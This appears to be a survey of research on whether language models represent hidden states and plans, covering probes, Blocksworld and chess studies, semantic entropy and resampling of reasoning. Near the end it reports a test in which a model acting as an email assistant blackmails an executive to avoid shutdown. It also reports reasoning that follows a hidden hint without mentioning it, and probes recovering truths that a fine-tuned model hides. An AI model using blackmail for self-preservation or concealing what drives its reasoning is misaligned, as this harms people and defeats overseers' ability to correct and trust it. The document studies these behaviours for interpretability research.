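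*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six open models not trained on such processes. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters ("... F Q V F ...") from one of 40 artificial processes. The model had to work out the process from the prompt while tracking the process's hidden state. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best-layer R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

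Part of that score is probably not specific to belief states. For three of the four process families, letter strings from simplified processes, with a memory of one letter or none, also gave surprisingly high scores. The full processes usually scored higher, and the gap tended to be larger where the theory predicted a larger one.

Balcells and colleagues then overwrote the part of the activations that encodes the belief state. When they inserted the belief state from a different string at the last ten positions, the model's next-letter probabilities moved towards those that the new belief state implies. A random belief state did not have this effect. But a belief state contains information about later letters as well as the next-letter prediction. That information is the important part for planning, and the experiments don't show whether the model uses it when it predicts those later letters.

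These inputs are still letter strings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a known state in something closer to prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction, which was the hidden state, stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on the documents and probed it for the belief state of an ideal observer who knows the ring and the exact effect of each direction on the text.

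The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe's top-ranked state was correct at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A second model could not have learned the ring, because it was trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven at random. It still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the same documents. So most of the probe's success comes from recognising which direction is influencing the recent words. Only the remaining 0.08 or so of R², the part a planning probe is meant to measure, can reflect knowledge of which state tends to follow which.

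### Testing equivalence from the output

Vafa and colleagues turned the Myhill–Nerode idea into tests that need only a model's output probabilities. They wanted a stricter test than whether the model's next move is legal, and they use a game based on Connect 4 to show why. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal as long as the column has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

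Their compression test uses two different prefixes that lead to the same state. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one prefix and check whether the model also accepts them after the other, meaning it gives every token a probability above 1%. The model fails the pair if it rejects any continuation. The distinction test uses prefixes that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are allowed after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after only that prefix. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

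"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection and the destination. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, or random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
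|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| With traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the model trained on shortest paths, but that model treated two routes to the same place as equivalent only 10% of the time.

The compression test is strict, since a model fails it with one error in 30 samples, but the failures had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, the share fell to 8%. The random-walk model, which did better on the tests, was almost unaffected by detours at these rates.

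They found a similar split in the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Eight language models of the time also did much better at solving seating puzzles than at recognising that two sets of clues leave the same arrangements open. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53.

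### Prose, one attribute at a time

The compression test needs two prefixes that lead to exactly the same state, and such pairs hardly exist in prose. Suppose two stories about a lost dog differ only in the dog's name, which is Max in one and Rex in the other. Their likely continuations differ because "Max" is far more likely to appear in the rest of the first story. Wording matters too, since a character may later quote an earlier sentence. In the coin example, the observer can forget an old toss because nothing later depends on it, but a writer can bring back any detail from the first page on the last. Exact equivalence therefore puts almost every prefix in a class of its own, which brings us back to 10^94 states.

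The definition becomes usable if it compares futures in only one respect. An attribute function g is a rule that turns a finished text Y into a label, such as whether the story ends happily, sadly or somewhere in between. Two prefixes then count as equivalent if

P(g(Y) = k | prefix 1) = P(g(Y) = k | prefix 2) for every label k.

In practice, the two sides only have to be close. The stories about Max and Rex now share a state, and a story about a shipwreck may share it too if its chances of each ending are the same. The labels recur across thousands of stories, which gives a probe enough examples to train on. One can estimate the probabilities by sampling many continuations of a prefix.

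The drawback is that someone has to choose g. Halfway through a detective story, a model may have fixed the murderer's identity but not the mood of the ending, and a probe for mood would miss that plan.

A causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, but the probabilities for one attribute generally don't update this way. Suppose a story about mountaineers and a story about a puppet theatre both have a 70% chance of a happy ending, and the next sentence in each is "Then the rope broke." The chance of a happy ending probably falls much further for the mountaineers. So P(g(Y) | prefix) works as a probe target but is not a full state, because it omits information that affects its own later values. Adding attributes would bring it closer to Littman and Sutton's list of predictions, but nobody knows which list would be enough for English.

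#### Attributes chosen by hand

Bigelow and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate ordinary stories after each sentence, from 0 to 10, on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear, and on six genres. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations as it read the story without the rating question. On 500 held-out stories, with ratings rescaled to 0–1, the typical error was 0.09 for both emotions and genres.

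They also included six arbitrary concepts with no expected relation to one another, and the error for these was almost as low, at 0.11. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model organises its predictions around the chosen attribute. The concepts were also hard to separate by intervention, since steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger as well.

These ratings describe the story so far. A story can be sad at the halfway point and still be very likely to end well, so probing for its present sadness is closer to probing for the current board in Othello than to probing for a plan. A study of planning would need labels that describe the ending.

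#### Searching without a chosen attribute

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to derive the states from the model's activations. The method takes features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and groups those that may jointly encode a single variable. If a group encodes a belief over three states, its activity should fill a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner and mixtures inside. Levinson found 13 candidate groups in Gemma-2-9B, an open model, using ordinary web text.

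A triangle can also appear when several features cover different situations, so Levinson checked whether position inside the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature. It did for five of the 13 groups, on samples near the corners, in the interior or both, and for none of three comparison groups of randomly chosen features. In one of the five, the corners seemed to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. This group also had the highest steering score, 0.419, but a random group reached 0.358, so the steering evidence is weak.

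The variables that Levinson's method suggested, such as grammatical person, formality and sentence complexity, mostly describe the current passage rather than a later event. On a small network trained on an artificial process with five known components, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. Nobody knows the true hidden states for Gemma and web text, so the 13 candidates also can't be checked against them.

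## Text tasks with a known world behind them

Investigators can avoid Levinson's problem by generating the text from a world whose state they know. A program simulates a small world, such as blocks on a table, and describes events there in simple sentences or a fixed notation. The language model receives only the text, and the investigators use the program's record of the world to label the model's activations.

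In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) give a formal argument for this design. If the investigator has an exact causal model of how the text was generated, then whether a language model represents the world becomes a definite question about whether its activations encode the causal model's hidden variables. They applied the idea to text about moving around a grid.

### One Blocksworld problem

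Blocksworld is a classic test for planning programs. A hand moves blocks one at a time until they form a required arrangement. A prompt in *PlanU* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, describes a starting position that comes to this:

- Blue is on red.
- Red and orange both stand on the table.
- Blue and orange are clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them.
- The hand is empty.

Suppose the goal is a single tower with red on blue and blue on orange. The hand can lift only a clear block, so there are two legal actions at the start: lift blue or lift orange. The shortest plan has four actions:

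1. Lift blue off red.
2. Put blue on orange.
3. Lift red off the table.
4. Put red on blue.

An investigator who probes the model just before the first action can use three kinds of label. The first two are lists of true and false propositions, some of which appear in the table.

| Proposition | Current state | Next state, after lifting blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is on red | true | false |
| Red is clear | false | true |
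| The hand is empty | true | false |
| The hand is holding blue | false | true |
| Blue is on orange | false | false |

The third kind of label is a later action, such as the hand lifting the red block in step 3. Only this label concerns a plan, because the current state follows from the text so far, and the next state follows from the text and one action.

Red is not clear at the start, so a probe that outputs "red" for step 3 is not just listing the blocks the hand could lift now. But the goal puts red at the top of the tower, so anyone who reads it can guess that red will move late. A probe for later actions therefore needs a text-only baseline, even in a world this small.

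### Tracking the present state

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for the current state in two worlds. Alchemy consists of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in a row of beakers, with a record of what each beaker holds after every instruction. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player does things like open chests and pick up keys. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, to continue the text in each world, and then froze them.

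To test a proposition such as "the second beaker has 2 green", the probe averages the activations at the words that introduce the second beaker. It also runs the proposition through the language model and averages those activations. A learned linear map compares the two averages, and the probe marks the best-matching proposition about that beaker as true. In TextWorld, it labels each proposition true, false or unknown, because the player may not have explored everything.

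The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every proposition right, first about a single entity (or pair of entities) and then about the whole world.

| Probe or guess | Alchemy, one entity | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, one entity | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, not fine-tuned | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
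| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

For a single beaker, T5 beats an untrained network by only about 11 percentage points, because many beakers never change. The gap is clearer in the whole-state scores, but the probe gets at least one beaker wrong in six cases out of seven.

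An intervention gave better evidence that the models use this information. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same starting beakers. The last instruction emptied the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They then replaced the part of the first text's activations describing the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. If these activations represent the beakers' contents, the model should now treat both beakers as empty and not suggest pouring from either. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmodified texts.

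Probing at the same location would not work in today's chat models. BART and T5 read the whole input with attention running in both directions, so the activations at the words that introduce a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, those activations are computed before the first instruction and cannot reflect it. The final token can attend to the whole text, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that its activation in Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently encode the contents of all seven boxes in stories about objects moving between them. Such a model can retrieve the contents of one box from the earlier text when they are needed, so storing a complete inventory would be of little use.

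Training on text alone also appears to leave models with an incomplete grasp of Alchemy. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gave a model access to the true state during training only. The model then predicted both the state and the text significantly better, which suggests that the baseline model had not been making full use of the state.

#### Asking through the notation

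Chess notation lets an investigator read a model's representation of the board without training a probe. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a small language model from scratch on 200,000 games. In their notation, "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. If the investigator supplies a game followed by "f1", the model's next token is its prediction of where that piece will go. A bishop on f1 can't move to g1, so the prediction "g1" would suggest that the model has lost track of the piece.

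The model named a legal destination in 97.7% of cases when prompted with the piece that actually moved next, and in 91.9% when prompted with another movable piece. To be able to prompt the model for a piece's current square, Toshniwal and colleagues randomly inserted piece names into 15% of the training moves. In at least 99.6% of cases, a prompt such as "N" (for knight) then produced the square of a knight that could legally move. With only 15,000 training games, and piece names inserted more often, the figure was about 90%.

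This method avoids the worry that a probe itself has learned the task, but it measures what the model can output, not what its activations contain. The destination test also mixes knowledge of the board with a preference for good moves. When Toshniwal and colleagues asked for all of a piece's legal destinations rather than just one, precision fell to about 86%, probably because the training games contained few pointless moves.

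### From the next state to later actions

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) probed for the next state. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on plans for Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and for a simple delivery problem. They compared three kinds of training plan: random legal moves, random legal moves that never return to an earlier state, and optimal plans. The resulting Blocksworld models reached the goal in 97%, 99% and 100% of new problems of the same size.

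For the probes, they stopped each plan at a random step, appended each possible next action, legal or not, and read the activations at that action's words. One set of probes predicted whether the action was legal, and another predicted which propositions would be true after it. Five blocks give at most 36 propositions: 20 of the form "x is on y", five each for blocks being on the table, clear or in the hand, and one for the empty hand.

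The legality probes were almost perfect from the middle layers on, although the models had seen only legal actions in training. The state probes predicted perfectly whether the hand was empty but did poorly on "x is on y", the proposition that describes the towers. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be because any particular "x is on y" is usually false, which gives a probe few positive examples.

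In Blocksworld, the models' output probabilities ranked every legal action above every illegal one in 80% of test plans for the model trained on random moves, 36% for the model trained on random moves without repeats, and 9% for the model trained on optimal plans. The third model solved every problem, and a probe could separate its legal actions from its illegal ones, but it assigned almost no probability to legal actions outside its plan. An investigator who relied on the output probabilities would have concluded that it had not learned the rules.

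On six-block problems, the models, in the same order, reached the goal in 0%, 53% and 59% of cases. On ten-block problems, they reached it in 0%, 0% and 6%. The legality probes still worked well on these larger problems, so a model can encode which actions are legal and still fail to find a plan. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use any of these representations.

#### Six steps in Blocksworld

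Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for later actions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B on fill-in-the-blank problems with up to six steps. Step 1 might read "pick-up", with the colour missing, and step 2 "stack white on-top-of", with the destination missing. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of plans. The researchers took 400 correct examples. Each test problem had a single shortest plan, so every later step had one right label.

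A linear probe on Llama-2's activations at the first step predicted the answer for the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. Accuracy for the sixth step rose when the probe used activations from later steps. First-step activations also predicted the answers for near steps more accurately than those for distant ones.

This is some evidence that the model represents a future action, but the guess is too weak a baseline. The sixth answer is where the last block lands, and the prompt states the goal, so a predictor given only the text might also do much better than 17%. Men and colleagues did not report such a predictor. The 0.51 is also the best score among several probes, and the test set had only about 80 examples, which gives a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

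Men and colleagues' intervention has a similar weakness. They blocked attention to the colours in all the earlier steps and then restored one step at a time. Restoring only step 2 raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24, and they concluded that the model was not just working one step ahead. But the colour in step 2 records part of what has already happened, and a model with no plan would still need it at step 6 to work out where the blocks are. To test for a plan, one would have to change the predicted sixth action inside the activations at step 1 and see whether the model then took a different action at step 6.

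### When the written board is wrong

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often describes the state of the problem. A study of tic-tac-toe shows why it is risky to use these descriptions as labels, even though they need no simulator.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The reward depended on whether the model followed the required format and whether its move was legal and correct. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in about three-quarters of the positions it had not trained on.

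In one of their examples, X is to move on this board:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| empty | O | X |
| X | empty | X |
| O | empty | O |

The model played the centre, the only best move because it completes the middle row. But in its reasoning it had written that the centre would win along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It could not win there because the bottom-right corner already holds an O.

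In another example, the board held two Xs, one O and six empty squares. The model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, then chose an optimal move. All four corners were optimal, however, so a random legal move would have been optimal two times in three. In a third example, the model wrote a plan in which the opponent had to reply in the centre, which was already occupied. Nagar and Tan count its move as optimal, but both legal moves lost immediately, so either would have counted. The first example is therefore the most informative of the three.

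A state written in the model's reasoning is not a reliable label for its internal state. Suppose an investigator had trained a probe using "one empty square" from the second trace as the label for the model's internal board. If the activations encoded the real board, the label would be false and the probe might fail, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had no board representation. If the probe succeeded, it might have found only what the model was about to write.

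This doesn't show that the model represented the board correctly and misreported it. Nagar and Tan's probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, even before the reinforcement learning. For the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block, the probe scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the model's move choices had improved greatly. Accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a text-character drawing instead of describing it in words. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to use cues in the prompt better rather than giving it new strategic concepts.

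Nagar and Tan used activation patching to locate the information that determines the model's move. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced the activation at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 with the one from the other board. The model then played the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. When the replacement came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in 12 cases. Patching in three middle layers had no effect. The late layers therefore contain board information that determines the move, regardless of what the model has written about the board.

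These were very small models on a very simple game, and larger ones may describe boards more accurately. With commercial models, the visible reasoning may also differ from the reasoning the model produced. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) used traces from Google's public interface in its study of Blocksworld, and notes that these traces are only high-level summaries.

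### Leaving the simulator's wording

Most of these probes were tested on text with the same format and vocabulary as their training text. Emami and colleagues added more blocks but kept the notation, and Li, Nye and Andreas tested new TextWorld games with the same kinds of object. The clearest test of a change in wording is in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024).

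Feng and colleagues used a program that picked two people and gave each a country, a food and an occupation, which makes six propositions. A template turned these into plain sentences, such as "Carol lives in Italy." GPT-3.5 then rewrote each set as a short story and translated the story into Spanish. The researchers trained their probes only on the template sentences, using activations from Tulu-2-13B, an open model.

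A propositional probe works in two stages. First, four linear probes scan the tokens for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each has one direction for every value on its list, such as Italy or Japan, and outputs nothing if no direction matches the activation strongly enough. Second, the propositional probe attaches each country, food and occupation to the name it most resembles along 50 directions that Feng and colleagues had found in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. Along these directions, "Carol" and "Italy" are similar if Carol lives in Italy.

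To find the directions, they erased the information linking names to countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where, and then searched for changes to the activations that restored the right answers. The model can therefore use these directions, whereas an ordinary probe may find directions that it can't use.

The table compares the probe with asking the model questions about the text. Overlap is the number of propositions that appear in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. A probe that lists five of the six true propositions and one false one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

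| Test text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| English stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

The probe therefore transferred to new wording and partly to a new language. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on English stories fell to 0.32. The probe also remained accurate in some cases where the model's answers did not. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the templates, asking the model recovered all six propositions in 7% of cases, while the probe recovered them in 98%. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text. The overlap with the truth was then 0.00 for the model's answers and 0.68 for the probe's output.

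But the labels still come from the simulator, so the probe can only report values from its four lists. If a story mentioned that Carol was afraid of dogs, the probe would miss it. The method also had trouble telling the second person from the third when a text described three people. All six propositions are already in the text, so the probe shows how the model understands that passage rather than what it plans for the next one.

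Probes for future words do worse outside the simulator. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) took passages from The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, let three models continue them, and trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes were no longer clearly better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. The probes were trained on only 1,000 passages, and the Sokoban network showed that a probe for the event exactly n steps ahead can fail even when a plan exists. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a probe like Men and colleagues' would work on ordinary prose.

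#### An essay has no rulebook

Under Blocksworld's rules, the listed propositions and the goal fully determine the legal actions and the best plans, however the problem is worded. Training on this text also encourages a model to track the propositions, since a model that doesn't will often predict illegal moves. Several of the studies fine-tuned their models on text from the simulated world, which may have strengthened or even created the representations that the probes later found.

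Suppose instead that a user tells a chatbot that they have lost their job, owe two months' rent and are thinking of selling their car. A propositional probe might well recover "the user is unemployed", which is much like "Carol works as a secretary". But the advice could depend mainly on the user's anxious tone, on the amount owed, or on what people usually say in reply to such messages. We can't tell from success in Blocksworld which of these the model uses. An investigator would have to alter each one in the activations and see whether the advice changed, and would still have to guess which things to alter.

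The later steps are even harder to label. Nobody can compute the correct third paragraph of an essay the way a solver can compute which block should move third. Men et al. acknowledge this limit for a much simpler task, explaining how to make a meal, which has no standard answer to check a plan against.

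## Replacing the list of legal moves with sampled continuations

Nobody can list every third paragraph that an essay could have, but a language model can write a hundred of them. Researchers use such samples in place of a list of legal moves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a prefix.
2. Sample N rollouts from it. They differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
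3. Sort the rollouts into groups, by final answer or by meaning.
4. Estimate the probability of each group as its share of the rollouts.

Suppose a story has reached the point where Anna receives a job offer from abroad, and the investigator samples 100 endings. Anna accepts in 55, declines in 30, and has not decided by the end of the other 15. The estimated probability that she declines is 30%, with a standard error of

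√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. The true probability therefore probably lies between 21% and 39%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and with only 10 rollouts it would be about 14 points.

The 15 undecided stories need their own group, because discarding them would raise the estimate for declining from 30% to 35%. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds a category for continuations that express none of the listed outcomes.

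The rules of chess determine every legal move, including terrible ones, but not how likely a model is to play each one. In open-ended text, we can estimate how likely a continuation is by sampling from the model, but only for continuations that appear in the sample.

### Grouping by meaning

Grouping is easy when the text ends in a multiple-choice answer. For free text, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group, using another language model to judge entailment.

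They sampled ten answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 2.3 if all ten differ in meaning. Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, which should vary from sample to sample. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it was lower for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one 79% of the time. For entropy computed from the exact wording, the figure was 69%, so grouping by meaning removes a good deal of irrelevant variation.

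The rule can also separate answers that most readers would group together. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the algorithm put the answers in separate groups and the model appeared uncertain.

Other methods group answers differently. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) links every pair of answers that entail each other and treats each connected set as a group, so a chain of links can join two answers that were not judged equivalent. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts answers into vectors and groups those whose similarity exceeds 0.75. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a method that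 uses degrees of similarity instead of cut-offs, but this method does not produce a list of separate options.

Longer texts are harder to group because they make many claims and may agree on only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues considered resampling sentences in biographies, but found that one version would describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. They instead broke each biography into factual claims, turned the claims into questions, and sampled answers. An investigator could do the same for a story by asking "Does Anna take the job?", but would again have to choose which attribute matters.

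### Finding where the outcome settles

Repeating the procedure at successive positions shows where the outcome changes. Anna's story might give these counts:

| Latest sentence | Accepts | Declines | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer arrives | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Anna phones her mother | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Her mother says that she is ill | 8 | 90 | 2 |

The first rise in "declines" (6 points) is smaller than the standard error of the difference (6.6 points). The second (54 points) is far too large to be noise. The ending is now nearly settled, although the story has not stated it. A planning probe would be most informative in this interval, but a human reader could also guess the ending from the mother's illness.

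Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied a finer version to GPT-3.5. They started from one text, in which the model took its most probable token at every step. At each position they considered every token w with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 completions after each. The outcome distribution at position t is then

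o_t = Σ_w p(w | prefix) × (distribution of outcomes after w)

A second model extracted the final answers, and a statistical test looked for sudden changes in o_t. This took about a million tokens per text, or $2 at the time, so the analysis covered only 30 texts for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
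| Questions that require several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| Mathematics with a free answer | 27% |
| Short stories | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |

In one text about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. Nearly all later rollouts ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a physics question, the outcome stayed open until the model wrote the first digit of its answer. The digit 9 had a probability of 54%, and 8, which began a different answer, had 29%.

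The physics example is evidence against early commitment to one answer. The software picks the token after the network has computed its activations, so those activations did not determine which answer would appear. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may settle on an outcome as they sample each token, whereas people usually have some idea of what they will say. A model could still represent both answers before the fork, or plan some other property of the text.

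The story task offers little help with open-ended writing. The prompt supplied two possible endings and told the model to use one of them, so the investigators still chose the options. Sudden changes along the original story were rare, but a different token could often have changed the ending. On average, a sampled story had only a 27% chance of reaching its end without a token that moved the ending probabilities by more than about 42 points.

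Some of the jumps in small samples are noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forking Fast* with two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 multiple-choice questions and 1.77 billion tokens. The noise fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, as the standard error formula predicts. With 1,000 samples at each position, the curves were smooth except at a few forking points.

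They used this regularity to pool samples from neighbouring positions between forks, which made sampling about four times as efficient without making forks harder to identify. At the very largest forks, though, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw data. Skipping positions is riskier. With 30 samples per position, the error near forks more than doubled when they sampled every 16 tokens instead of every 4. The experiments had only five outcomes (A, B, C, D or other), and nobody knows whether the efficiency gain carries over to free text.

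### Resampling sentences in written reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 rollouts per sentence, an average solution needed about 14,400 rollouts.

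To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the final answers after the original sentence with those from rollouts in which the model wrote something different in its place. They scored the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. They excluded replacements similar in meaning to the original, since a paraphrase is a poor test of whether the content mattered.

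Stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer at once takes less compute than resampling. These forced answers changed most after calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal first. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence under resampling, but not when the model was forced to answer, because it had not yet done the conversion.

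Resampling is therefore better for finding where a text is heading, while forcing an answer is better for finding what the model can already answer. But sentence 13 is a written plan, so its effect on the answer is not evidence of an unwritten plan.

Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect, because the model may write the same idea a little later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a test where a model acting as a company's email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. An idea that keeps returning from the same prefix is a reasonable candidate for an unwritten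 plan, though the earlier text may just make it the obvious next step.

A model's answer sometimes settles gradually over the course of its reasoning rather than at a single point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

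A study of how a model judges job applicants used a design that needs less compute. It generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. Averaging over similar sentences gives the typical effect of, say, calling a candidate overqualified, but one resample can't give the distribution of outcomes at any particular sentence.

### The outcome distribution as a probe target

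To train a probe on outcome distributions, the investigator pairs the activation at the end of each prefix with the estimated probabilities p_k. The probe outputs probabilities q_k, and training reduces the cross-entropy −Σ_k p_k log q_k. At the point in Anna's story where the job offer arrives, the target probabilities are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

A single rollout would probably be labeled "accepts", as would one from a prefix after which Anna accepts 99 times in 100. A probe trained on one label per prefix could still learn the right probabilities from enough prefixes, but the investigator could not check the probability at any one prefix. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also separates the distribution over future runs from the one run that took place.

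In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) reduced the distribution to a single label, high or low semantic entropy. Linear probes on four models giving short answers ranked a high-entropy case above a low-entropy one 70–95% of the time, and did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising that type of question. Entropy also doesn't show which outcome is likely. It is the same whether Anna accepts in 70% of stories and declines in 30%, or the other way round.

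In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the full distribution, using ten multiple-choice mathematics questions and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the KL divergence between the predicted and estimated distributions.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's own activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Probe on the activations of Gemma, another model, reading the same text | 0.19 |
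| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

The Gemma probe is a text-only baseline, because Gemma's activations contain nothing about Llama except what the text reveals. Most of the predictable information was evidently in the text. The remaining gap of 0.08 may reflect something internal to Llama, but Gemma was the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, and may have represented the text less well. The test also held out token positions rather than whole questions. Outcome distributions change little between forks, so a probe could score well by recognising a passage from its training data.

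Zur and colleagues also steered Llama towards a chosen answer from different positions in the text. In a question about profit and loss, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and almost never afterwards. This fits the idea that steering works while the outcome is still open. But by then the text already indicated a loss, so the failure need not reflect an internal commitment.

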